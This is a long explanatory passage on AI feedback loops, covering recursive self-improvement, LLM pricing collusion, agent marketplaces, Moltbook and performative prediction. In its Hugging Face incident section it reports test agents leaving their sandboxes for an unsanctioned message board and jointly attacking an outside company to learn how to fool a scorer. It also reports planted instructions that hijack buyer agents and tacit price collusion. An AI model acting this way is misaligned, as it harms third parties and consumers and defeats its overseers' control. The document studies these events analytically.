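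The share of code that a model writes says little about how much faster research goes. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect figures that come closer, several of them also from AI companies:

- The number of lines of code that each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a survey by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, put their own gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times.
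- In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time against human researchers. Claude models from 2025 managed 50%.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months.

All of these figures have weaknesses. An increase in code can just mean that the code is longer, and people judge their own speed badly. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They also cite a 2025 study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

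Spending is at least harder to exaggerate. Willison reproduces a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's use of AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. He guesses that the steepest part of the rise began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The chart doesn't measure how much faster the researchers made discoveries.

### When progress would feed on itself

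Writers use "recursive self-improvement" in different senses, according to a research note by two economists at METR (2026). Some mean any feedback from a model's abilities to better models, others mean feedback strong enough to speed up growth, and others mean improvement without people. At least some feedback clearly exists already, so the disagreement is about how strong it is.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper by the research group Forethought, models a world in which AI has fully automated AI research. In the model, the number of chips stays constant and only software improves. Better software supplies more research labour, which produces better software, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

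The outcome depends on a number, *r*. If every doubling of cumulative research effort *E* yields *r* doublings of software *S*, then *S* = *E*ʳ in suitable units. If software supplies the effort, *E* grows at a rate equal to *S*. For software to double, *E* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), while the rate at which effort arrives doubles. Each doubling of software therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

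times as long as the one before. For *r* = 1.2 this is 0.89, so progress speeds up. For *r* = 0.8 it is 1.19, so progress slows down, although software continues to improve. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about three years when *r* is 1.2 and about twelve when *r* is 0.8. A company well ahead of its rivals would gain much more from the faster case.

With *r* = 1.2, the formula also gives infinitely many doublings in about four and a half years, which is impossible. The philosopher Toby Ord explains that the equations leave out the time each loop takes, since people or AI systems must train a new model and put it to work before it can help. Growth can only become infinite at a fixed date if that time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If training always takes at least a month, growth may still be faster than exponential for a while, but it never becomes infinite.

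### Whether the loop is that strong now

AI hasn't fully automated research, so a doubling of software doesn't yet double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add two factors to the condition. They measure ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. In simplified notation, progress sustains its own acceleration if

*r* × *u* × *c* > 1

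Here *u* is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index, and *c* measures how many points the index rises when algorithms improve. In Forethought's model, *u* × *c* equals 1, so only *r* remains.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate *c* at 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They put *r* at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The condition then requires *u* to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. At that level, the 4.5 points double research effort.

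To estimate how much each point actually raises engineers' productivity, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave engineers no help at the time of the first model and made them four times as productive by the time of the second. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so each point added about 9%. This is below the 15% threshold, and they conclude that progress doesn't yet sustain its own acceleration. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to raise productivity about elevenfold.

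Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counting every stage of development, improves tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7%. A true fourfold gain would then be enough, but a twofold gain, at about 4% a point, would not. So the conclusion depends heavily on how much the engineers overestimated their own speed. And since *u* seems to be rising as models improve, its average over the past eighteen months may understate its present value.

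Forecasters disagree as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 study of whether the growth rate of effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. The median estimate of the chance was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic put the chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60%. His estimate answers a different question, because a system could build its successor without making progress any faster.

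### What could stall it

A loop can be strong enough for a year and then weaken. Suppose training a model takes two steps of 50 hours each, and AI can speed up only one of them. If AI makes that step ten times faster, the total falls from 100 hours to 55. However much faster that step gets, the total never falls below 50. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth to come in spurts like this, because AI probably helps most where a computer can check the result quickly. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare agents to robots in an orchard that pick only the low-hanging fruit.

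AI research also needs chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 to train the final versions of its models, and most of the rest on experiments. A thousand AI researchers would be of limited use if they had to wait for the same machines. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power, using data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Some algorithms also bring their full benefit only in very large training runs, so inventing them sooner wouldn't help until enough chips were available.

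More chips would ease these limits, which connects the software loop to the revenue loop that Todd describes. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both loops together. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of research elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. Ord's objection applies to that date too, but the simulation shows how a small contribution from the rest of the economy can keep a software loop going. People elsewhere in the economy can also refuse to contribute. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

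*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that a system gets good at solving problems only if it has a supply of them, and that the supply comes from slow, expensive work in the real world. If so, an AI system confined to a data centre could become excellent at improving code but remain poor at running a mill. Cunningham and colleagues allow for the same possibility by separating the narrow abilities that speed up AI research from the broad ones that the economy needs. METR finds none of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming and doesn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

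Landry's argument depends more on the difference between narrow and broad ability than on the exact value of *r*. The strong reading requires machinery that maintains itself, and software that improves while running on a fixed stock of chips doesn't replace the chips that fail. The software could help bring about self-maintaining machinery by designing better robots and factories, but somebody would still have to build the first ones.

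## How AI systems affect each other through markets, messages and shared workspaces

AI systems can change one another's behaviour without training or building one another. One agent can change something that both use, and the other can respond, as with the rival bakeries' agents and the mill's list price. Biologists call this kind of coordination stigmergy. For example, an ant leaves a scent trail on its way back from food, other ants follow the trail and add to it, and the colony settles on a route that no ant planned.

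AI agents can affect each other by changing prices, posts and files that other agents respond to. The effect can be very fast, as in the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading helped drive US share prices down and back up in well under an hour. Agents also need far fewer connections to communicate through a shared place. Linking every pair of 1,200 agents directly takes 1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 links, but connecting each agent to one noticeboard takes only 1,200. An operator who wants to keep agents apart therefore has to consider everything they can all write to, as well as the channels meant for messages.

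### High prices without an agreement

Most of the evidence on this kind of coordination concerns prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running score of how well each action has worked in each situation and gradually favours those with high scores. They consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one program cut its price, its rivals cut theirs for a while and then gradually returned to the high price.

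A worked example shows why this response keeps prices up. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, reuse the same market and give its demand formula. Suppose two mills each spend $10 to produce a sack of flour and charge *p*₁ and *p*₂ dollars. In each round, the first mill sells

*q*₁ = 100 × *A*₁ / (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + 1), where *A*ᵢ = e^((2 − *p*ᵢ/10) / 0.25)

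The 1 stands for customers who buy from neither mill. At the competitive price, neither mill can earn more by changing its own price alone. A single owner of both mills would charge more. Solving the formula for these cases, and for a one-round price cut, gives:

| | First mill's price | Second mill's price | First mill's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | $14.73 | $14.73 | $223 |
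| Both charge what a single owner would | $19.25 | $19.25 | $337 |
| First mill undercuts | $16.62 | $19.25 | $412 |

The first mill gains about $75 once by undercutting the second. If the second mill cuts its price in response and both charge the competitive price for a while, the first mill loses about $114 in each of those rounds, so a single round of retaliation outweighs the gain. A program that has met this response often enough will stop undercutting, and customers will pay 31% more for flour.

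Q-learning programs need long and costly training before they reach this point, and competitors can exploit them, so many economists doubted that firms would use them. Language models don't need that training. Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 set prices for each of two firms for 300 rounds. In every round, the model received both firms' past prices, its own firm's sales and profits, and notes it had written in the round before. Its instructions were to seek the highest long-run profit, and they didn't mention cooperation or that the rival was also a program.

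Fish and colleagues ran 21 sessions with each of two sets of instructions. One set warned against actions that undermine profitability, and the other pointed out that pricing below a competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both sets, but they were higher with the warning, sometimes higher than a single owner would charge, and total profits came close to the maximum. A phrase that looks harmless to everyone involved, including its writer, could therefore raise a firm's prices.

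To test for a cause, Fish and colleagues reset sessions to an early round, replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the model continue. It then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that concern about price wars contributes to the result, but such concern probably doesn't explain all of it, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans mentioned a price war.

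In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that the results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and when the competing firms use different pricing programs. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes such outcomes as "autonomous algorithmic collusion", meaning that AI systems arrive at prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to collude. The simulated market makes this easier in some ways, because its customers follow a formula and no third firm enters when the other two start making unusual profits.

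Evidence from real markets is thinner. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) of German petrol stations that had begun using pricing software in the previous decade. The stations didn't announce when they adopted it, so the researchers inferred the date from sudden changes in how each station set prices. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose if both had apparently adopted the software, but not if only one had. This pattern fits weaker competition better than it fits improved demand forecasts, which would presumably have helped a single adopter too.

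Fish and colleagues also cite Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), who found that AI pricing jobs have grown more than tenfold as a share of all pricing jobs since 2010, and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That doesn't show that the software raised markups, because firms that could already raise prices may have been keener to buy it. Several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools, as has Xianyu, a large Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods.

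### When agents buy from agents

Agents may also act for the customers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) describe a simulated market they built at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A typical customer wants a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent searches a list of restaurants and sends them questions. The restaurants' agents answer and make offers, and her agent pays for one. If the restaurant meets every requirement, she gains *V* − *P*, where *P* is the price she pays and *V* is twice the average price of the dishes she wanted. Otherwise, she loses *P*.

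When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to customers' highest possible total gain. With an ordinary search, the commercial models did worse, but still better than choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes, regardless of music and seating. When the list of results grew from 3 restaurants to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

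The customers' agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. They did so 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses may then gain more by replying faster than by improving what they sell. Their test of whether the order of search results matters used identical businesses. If the offers in this test were also equally good, customers lost nothing by taking the first. But if a bakery's agent never waits for a second quote, every mill has a reason to answer within seconds, which a human salesperson can't do. Buyers' agents could therefore push people out of selling without anyone intending it.

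Some businesses in the market listed invented awards in their descriptions, or included text written to look like instructions to the customer's agent. The fake instructions often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send all their payments to the business using them, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The market was static, so businesses didn't gain or lose a reputation and agents didn't learn from bad purchases. Reputation or learning might correct some of this behavior. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier.

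An agent's choice can also depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the description. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had language models choose between human-written descriptions of products and scientific papers and descriptions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The models mostly preferred the AI-written ones. Laurito and colleagues argue that this could put people at a disadvantage wherever AI systems make the choices. The preference wouldn't be a bias, though, if the AI-written text was better, and they and their critics later discussed how the models' choices compared with those of human judges.

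*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the data and did not detect that models prefer their own text to other models' text. The preference for AI-written text can therefore cross between companies' products, unlike subliminal learning, which has worked only between models with a shared base. If buyers' agents favour AI-written product pages, mills will have AI write them. These pages can then become training data for later models.

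### Habits that groups of agents settle on

Agents that meet repeatedly can develop a common habit that nobody chose for them. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested this with a naming game. The game paired agents at random from a group of 24, and each agent picked one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could remember only its last five games, and its instructions didn't mention a larger group.

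With three of the four models, the whole group was using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents reached agreement at a similar speed. The winning letter differed from run to run, although the agents and the rules stayed the same. This supports the modest reading of Landry's claim, that early events shape how AI systems later deal with each other.

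Some letters won more often than others, even when no single agent seemed to favour them. In a version with only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents picked M 50.8% of the time in their first game, which is consistent with chance. They nearly always kept their letter after a match and switched after a mismatch, so their second choices were balanced too. A bias first appeared in the third game, so a developer who tested only one agent's first choice would have missed it. Among agents that had failed to match in both earlier games, those that had played M and then Q returned to M in 85% of cases, while those that had played Q and then M returned to Q in only 45%. Overall, M's share of third choices rose to about 56%, and every extra M made a later match on M more likely.

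Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always played the losing letter, to see how many it would take to change the group's habit. The share needed ranged from 2% with Llama 3, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67% with Llama 2. A similar experiment with people had found a threshold of 25%. The 2% result suggests that someone who controls very few agents could sometimes steer many. But the agents in the group had nothing to lose by switching letters, while a bakery would probably notice if its agent picked up a habit that cost it money. Each group also consisted of copies of one model, which may make agreement easier than in a mixed market.

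### A social network for agents

Researchers could observe agents outside the laboratory on Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site meant mainly for AI agents. According to *Let There Be Claws* (2026), the site reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February 2026. Some of the posts that spread early on were about "Crustafarianism", a mock religion concerned with memory and identity.

It is hard to establish how much of this the agents did by themselves. The site seems to have done little to check whether a person or a program ran an account, and people could tell their agents what to post. *Let There Be Claws* concludes that the public record can't show how much came from people's prompts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which tries to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour, cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. A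 strange post on Moltbook is therefore weak evidence of what agents do when people leave them alone.

Patterns across the whole site may be more informative than single posts. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found about as many interactions as in human networks of the same size, but much more clustering, meaning that two accounts that had both dealt with a third were unusually likely to have dealt with each other. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) looked for leaders by scoring accounts each day on how much attention they received from other influential accounts. A few accounts dominated early on, but their influence faded as the site grew, and no lasting group of leaders replaced them. These measurements share the posts' weakness, because people may have been behind many of the accounts.

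### The Hugging Face incident

Leaders did emerge a few months later, among agents that were all trying to pass the same test. In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a virtual computer closed off from the others. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI hadn't sanctioned. About 700 of them had also joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

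People set up the conditions for the incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test ran with fewer safeguards than the company's public products have, and that its agents rarely gave up on a task, even one that seemed impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

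The board began when an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in a storage system that the other agents could reach. Leaving the request was an AI–world interaction, because it stayed where the agent had put it, and it led to an AI–AI interaction when other agents found it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages.

At first, many messages were questions and requests. Later, agents mostly shared information, ideas and tools, above all for cheating on the test, and divided the work among themselves. One agent became a coordinator. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 agents in a random sample of 30 had received work that could be traced back to it. The group also developed conventions, such as posting HOLD or VETO to stop others from interfering. Some agents risked failing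 their own task to run experiments whose results might help the others.

METR and OpenAI differ somewhat on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The agents already had a way to produce the answers to their tasks, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the automated scorer would also check how they found each answer. METR thinks they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' attempts to look up solutions, though it also describes their reasoning about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents found their answers, so the attack did not improve their results.

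When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them soon joined it. METR found that they recognised the attack was outside their task, but expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI describes an agent that at first did not run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one went ahead. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The 90% figure leaves out most of the agents in the test, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands and the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of the total.

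Agents left notes for each other in the same storage system from May until early July, when OpenAI rebuilt it and cleared the notes. But new agents set up another board almost at once. OpenAI believes the habit came from training models to work together, so the behaviour depended on people's earlier choices as well as on what the agents found in the storage system.

This case contains most of Landry's sequence. People gave AI systems a task and some access, the systems changed things outside themselves, and those changes drew in more systems. But the strong reading also requires the loop to produce more machinery, and these agents gained information and access but added no computers of their own. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended. OpenAI began stopping the remaining runs on 19 July, after a security alert. It could have acted sooner,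 because one of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board in late May. But the people who handled the first security incident in July didn't know how significant that was.

The number of messages is more certain than the motive. METR had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, and it sometimes took a while to notice their errors. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR couldn't question the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

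### Laboratory, market and incident

Laboratory experiments are the best of these sources for finding causes. Fish and colleagues could rerun a session with one sentence changed, and Ashery and colleagues could start the same group 40 times. But the researchers also chose the number of firms, how customers behaved and the consequences of a mistake, so the size of an effect in a simulation is a poor guide to its size in a real flour market.

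Market data can show the size of an effect when real money is at stake, but the cause is hard to identify. Nobody can rerun the German petrol market without the pricing software, and outsiders often can't tell which prices a program set. Moltbook has a similar problem because it recorded real activity but not who was responsible for it.

An incident can prove that a behaviour is possible, even one nobody had thought to test for. The Hugging Face case shows that agents can coordinate on a large scale against their operator's intentions, but not how often they would do so in ordinary use, which may depend heavily on the safeguards. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell, with the largest reduction more than 100-fold.

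## Exogenous and endogenous change, and how to measure each

Change is exogenous if it comes from outside the system under study and endogenous if the system produces it. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI launched the agents but didn't tell them to set up a message board, and much of what they did there was a response to other agents. If the system is the group of agents, the launch was exogenous and the growth of the board was largely endogenous.

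Landry's argument uses the same two words for where control comes from, so the off switch is exogenous and trained values are endogenous.

A change can fit one meaning without fitting the other. When the bakeries' agents order extra flour because the mill's stock is falling, no customer has asked for more bread, so the surge is endogenous to the agents and the stock they watch. But the mill's owner can end it from outside by closing the ordering page for an afternoon. Evidence that AI systems drive each other's behaviour therefore doesn't show that people have lost the power to stop them, so Landry has to argue for that loss separately.

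Whether a change is exogenous or endogenous also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. The purchasing manager's instruction to her agent is exogenous to a system made up only of agents, but endogenous to the flour trade as a whole, which includes her.

### How many events one request sets off

Suppose people send a group of agents 100 requests an hour. Each event, whether it is a request or an agent's action, directly triggers *n* further events on average. This *n* is the branching ratio. The requests trigger 100*n* events, those trigger 100*n*², and so on. If *n* is below 1, the total per hour is

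100 × (1 + *n* + *n*² + …) = 100 / (1 − *n*)

If outside events occur at rate *m*, the total rate is *m*/(1 − *n*). Outside events make up a share 1 − *n* of the total, and the system generates the remaining share *n* itself.

A Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes described in 1971, adds timing to this. Seismologists use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks. The expected rate of events at time *t* is

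*λ*(*t*) = *m* + Σ *h*(*t* − *t*ᵢ)

The sum runs over all past events, which happened at times *t*ᵢ. The function *h* gives the extra rate that an event causes after a given delay, and the area under *h* is *n*.

The table below uses assumed values for illustration. The last column also assumes that a triggered event follows its trigger after one minute on average, with short delays more common than long ones.

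| Branching ratio *n* | Events per hour from 100 requests | Share from people | Time for activity to halve if people stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 50% | 1.4 minutes |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 10% | 7 minutes |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 1% | 69 minutes |

Even in the bottom row, where the figure is only 1%, all the activity depends on people, because every chain of events began with a request. If the requests stop, the activity eventually stops too, though this takes longer when *n* is high. At *n* = 0.99, the agents would need about 15 hours to slow from 10,000 events an hour to one.

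If *n* is above 1, a single request can start a chain that never ends, although many chains still die out by chance (about 82% of them at *n* = 1.1). Like *g* in the flour market, *n* couldn't stay above 1 forever.

Activity can continue without people even when *n* is below 1, because outside events don't have to be human requests. A timer that makes an agent check prices every morning also counts towards *m*. The branching ratio measures how strongly events trigger further events, but it can't show on its own whether the process depends on people.

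### The flash crash and the share of trading that feeds on itself

The best-known attempt to estimate *n* for a human institution is *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012), which studied E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts that follow an index of large US companies. It counted each change in the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices as an event, which gave about 24 million events between 1998 and 2010. It fitted a Hawkes process to stretches of 10 to 30 minutes.

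Filimonov and Sornette's estimate of *n* was about 0.3 from 1998 to mid-2000. It rose to 0.6 by 2002 and has mostly stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 since 2007. In the model, the share of price changes due to outside news therefore fell from about 70% to less than 30%. To check whether busier trading alone could explain the rise, they kept the number of price changes in each day but scattered their times at random. The estimates from the scattered data were far lower, so the rise reflects how the changes cluster.

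They attribute the rise to automated trading, which grew enormously in the same years. But the model doesn't distinguish price changes caused by people from those caused by programs, so an *n* of 0.75 means only that the market generated most of its own price changes, whether or not computers were responsible.

They also compared two days in spring 2010 with similar falls in price and similar surges in volume. On 27 April, the rating agency Standard & Poor's cut Greece's debt rating, and *n* stayed in its normal range. On 6 May, the day of the flash crash, markets were already nervous about Greece when a large order set off a flurry of automated trading. The price of the futures dropped, and the fall spread to other markets, where some prices fell by up to 60%. That day *n* peaked at 0.95, up from an average of 0.72. In the model, each piece of outside news leads to 20 price changes at that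 peak, counting the first, compared with fewer than 4 at the average level.

Filimonov and Sornette found that *n* was already unusually high about 15 minutes before the peak, and suggested that such estimates could help forecast crashes. Two days chosen in hindsight can't show how often the signal would give a false alarm. But the comparison shows why the distinction is useful, since price and volume looked much the same on both days.

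### Why the estimates disagree

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, analysed the same contract and found that *n* had stayed close to 1 from 1998 to 2011. The two studies differed mainly in how long they let a price change keep triggering others. Filimonov and Sornette had assumed that its influence fades exponentially, and their short windows left out any effect that took longer than half an hour. Hardiman and colleagues fitted a power law, which fades much more slowly, to two months of data at a time.

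They also tried to explain why the other method had shown a rise. They generated artificial data in which *n* was always 1 but reactions got faster over the years, as they had in the real market. When they applied Filimonov and Sornette's method to these data, the estimated *n* was below 1 and rose steadily. So faster trading could have moved existing feedback into the half-hour window without creating any more.

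In a reply, *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*, Filimonov and Sornette (2013) simulated events that never triggered each other but changed the outside rate from time to time. The fitted *n* was close to 1, though the true *n* was 0. Likewise, if many of the bakery's customers order on Friday mornings because the weekend is coming, a researcher who assumes a constant outside rate will conclude that the orders are triggering each other. Filimonov and Sornette also found that a few unusually long gaps between events can push up estimates based on a power law. They concluded that the evidence didn't support an *n* near 1 and that their own results stood.

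Each side thus found a real weakness in the other's method. Filimonov and Sornette had conceded in 2012 that short windows make *n* look too small. The review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) reports that Hardiman and Bouchaud later confirmed their result with a method that doesn't assume how influence fades. In Filimonov and Sornette's favor, *Social feedback amplifies emotional language in online video live chats* (2024), which applies the model to viewers' comments, warns that assuming a constant outside rate has produced false values of *n* near 1 for both markets and earthquakes.

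The dispute is still open. *Event definition and the branching ratio* (2026) finds that a higher *n* with a lower outside rate can fit stock quotes about as well as a lower *n* with a higher outside rate, even when the model lets the outside rate vary by day and half-hour. *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (2026) finds a similar problem in theory, because very slow feedback looks almost the same as a steady flow of outside events.

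Averaging over time is a bigger problem for detecting runaway loops. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (2026) shows that if *n* temporarily rises above 1, a standard fit to the whole record gives a value just below 1. In one simulation with *n* at 1.35 during the burst, about 92% of all events were triggered, which a researcher could easily read as a steady *n* of 0.92. An average over a month of agents' activity could likewise hide a runaway loop that lasted an hour.

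The size of the error matters because the total number of events depends so heavily on *n* when *n* is near 1. Raising *n* from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the total. An operator of AI agents may be able to avoid some of the guesswork, because logs can record which message or file prompted an action, which stock market records generally can't. The logs would still miss influence that passes through something unrecorded, such as a price on another firm's website.

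### Models that change the data they learn from

The Hawkes process counts events but doesn't describe what a model learns from them. When a company deploys a model and retrains it on new data, the model's own predictions can affect that data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. The bank charges borrowers it considers risky a higher interest rate, which makes more of them default. The new data are real, unlike in model collapse, but the model has changed the circumstances of the people they describe.

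A version of one of their worked examples, with assumed numbers, shows how such a loop can settle. A bank divides applicants into two equal groups. Before it uses any model, 70% of the riskier group and 30% of the safer group default. For every percentage point by which the bank's prediction for the riskier group exceeds 50%, higher interest rates raise that group's default rate by a quarter of a point. For every point by which its prediction for the safer group falls below 50%, lower interest rates reduce that group's default rate by the same amount.

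The first model predicts 70% for the riskier group, which is 20 points above 50%, so defaults rise by 5 points to 75%. The bank retrains the model, which now predicts 75%, and defaults rise to 76.25%. Each further change is a quarter of the one before, and the figure settles at about 76.7%. At that point the prediction is correct, and retraining no longer changes it. The total rise above 50% is 20 / (1 − 0.25) points, the same formula as *m*/(1 − *n*).

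Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for this. Let *θ* stand for the model's settings and *D*(*θ*) for the data that result from using the model. Each retraining chooses the settings that minimise the average loss, a measure of error, on the data from the previous model. The process is sure to settle at a single point if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*

Here *ε* is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model. *γ* measures how sharply the loss rises as the settings move away from the best ones. *β* limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the settings or the data change. Retraining settles if the data shift little enough in response to the model, compared with how firmly they determine the best model. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most *εβ*/*γ*, which has the same role as *g* in the flour market.

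If the condition fails, retraining may still settle, but it may also cycle between predictions. Suppose a navigation app predicts a jam on a bridge, so drivers avoid the bridge and it stays clear. The retrained model predicts a clear bridge, drivers return, and the bridge is jammed. No single prediction is right once drivers have heard it. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) suggests using a mixture of several models instead of one, which avoids this problem without needing the condition.

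A loop that settles may still settle on a bad outcome. In the bank example, the model with the smallest squared error would predict 90% for the riskier group, and 80% of them would then default. Pushing the groups apart makes defaults easier to predict, so a bank that cared only about accuracy would benefit from causing more of them. A stable model can also predict badly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which retraining settles on the model with the largest error of any model, once its effect on the data is included. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under an extra condition, the stable model and the most accurate one are close when *ε* is small, so both problems are mainly a concern when people react strongly.

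These mathematical results hold whenever their assumptions do, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, stresses that the guarantee disappears if any one assumption fails. Language models generally don't meet the assumption about *γ*, because very different settings can fit the same data equally well. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated loan scoring with real credit records, but they had to assume how applicants would respond. For most AI systems in use, nobody has a good estimate of *ε*.

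### Training for a world that doesn't react

Many AI agents do not encounter a world that reacts to them until their developers release them. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues argued in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (June 2026) that this is a basic flaw in how companies build AI. Developers train models on fixed collections of text and score them on fixed tests, so they treat the world as exogenous to the agent, even though people, institutions and other AI systems will adapt to the agent.

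For example, suppose the bakery's agent finds in last year's records that a mill cuts its price by $1 a sack late on Fridays, when it has flour left over. The agent moves all its orders to Friday afternoon. Based on the old records, this should save $1 a sack. But the mill notices, ends the discount and adds a 50-cent charge for Friday loading, so the bakery pays 50 cents more than before.

Trivedi and colleagues call the difference between an agent's performance on historical data and its performance in use the train-test-deploy gap. They call an agent's training self-undermining if a change that improves its performance on historical data worsens its performance in use. Their proof splits the effect of such a change into a direct gain and a loss from the reaction to it. For the bakery, these are the $1 it would gain if the mill didn't react and the $1.50 it loses because the mill does.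 Training is self-undermining when the loss is larger than the gain.

The proof assumes that the others' reactions hurt the agent's owner and are large enough, and the conclusion then follows by little more than addition. It shows that the problem is possible, but not how common it is. The pricing programs that Calvano and Fish studied with their colleagues are a counterexample to any general rule that such reactions hurt owners, because the programs' reactions to each other raised both firms' profits. Trivedi and colleagues rightly cite such pricing as bad for society, but the programs didn't undermine their owners.

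Much of their other evidence shows only that the world reacts. They cite findings that habitual users of satellite navigation form weaker mental maps of places, and that automated devices on an electricity grid can all respond to the same price signal at once and make demand swing. They invented their opening scenario, in which booking agents reserve restaurant tables nobody will use and restaurants respond by overbooking.

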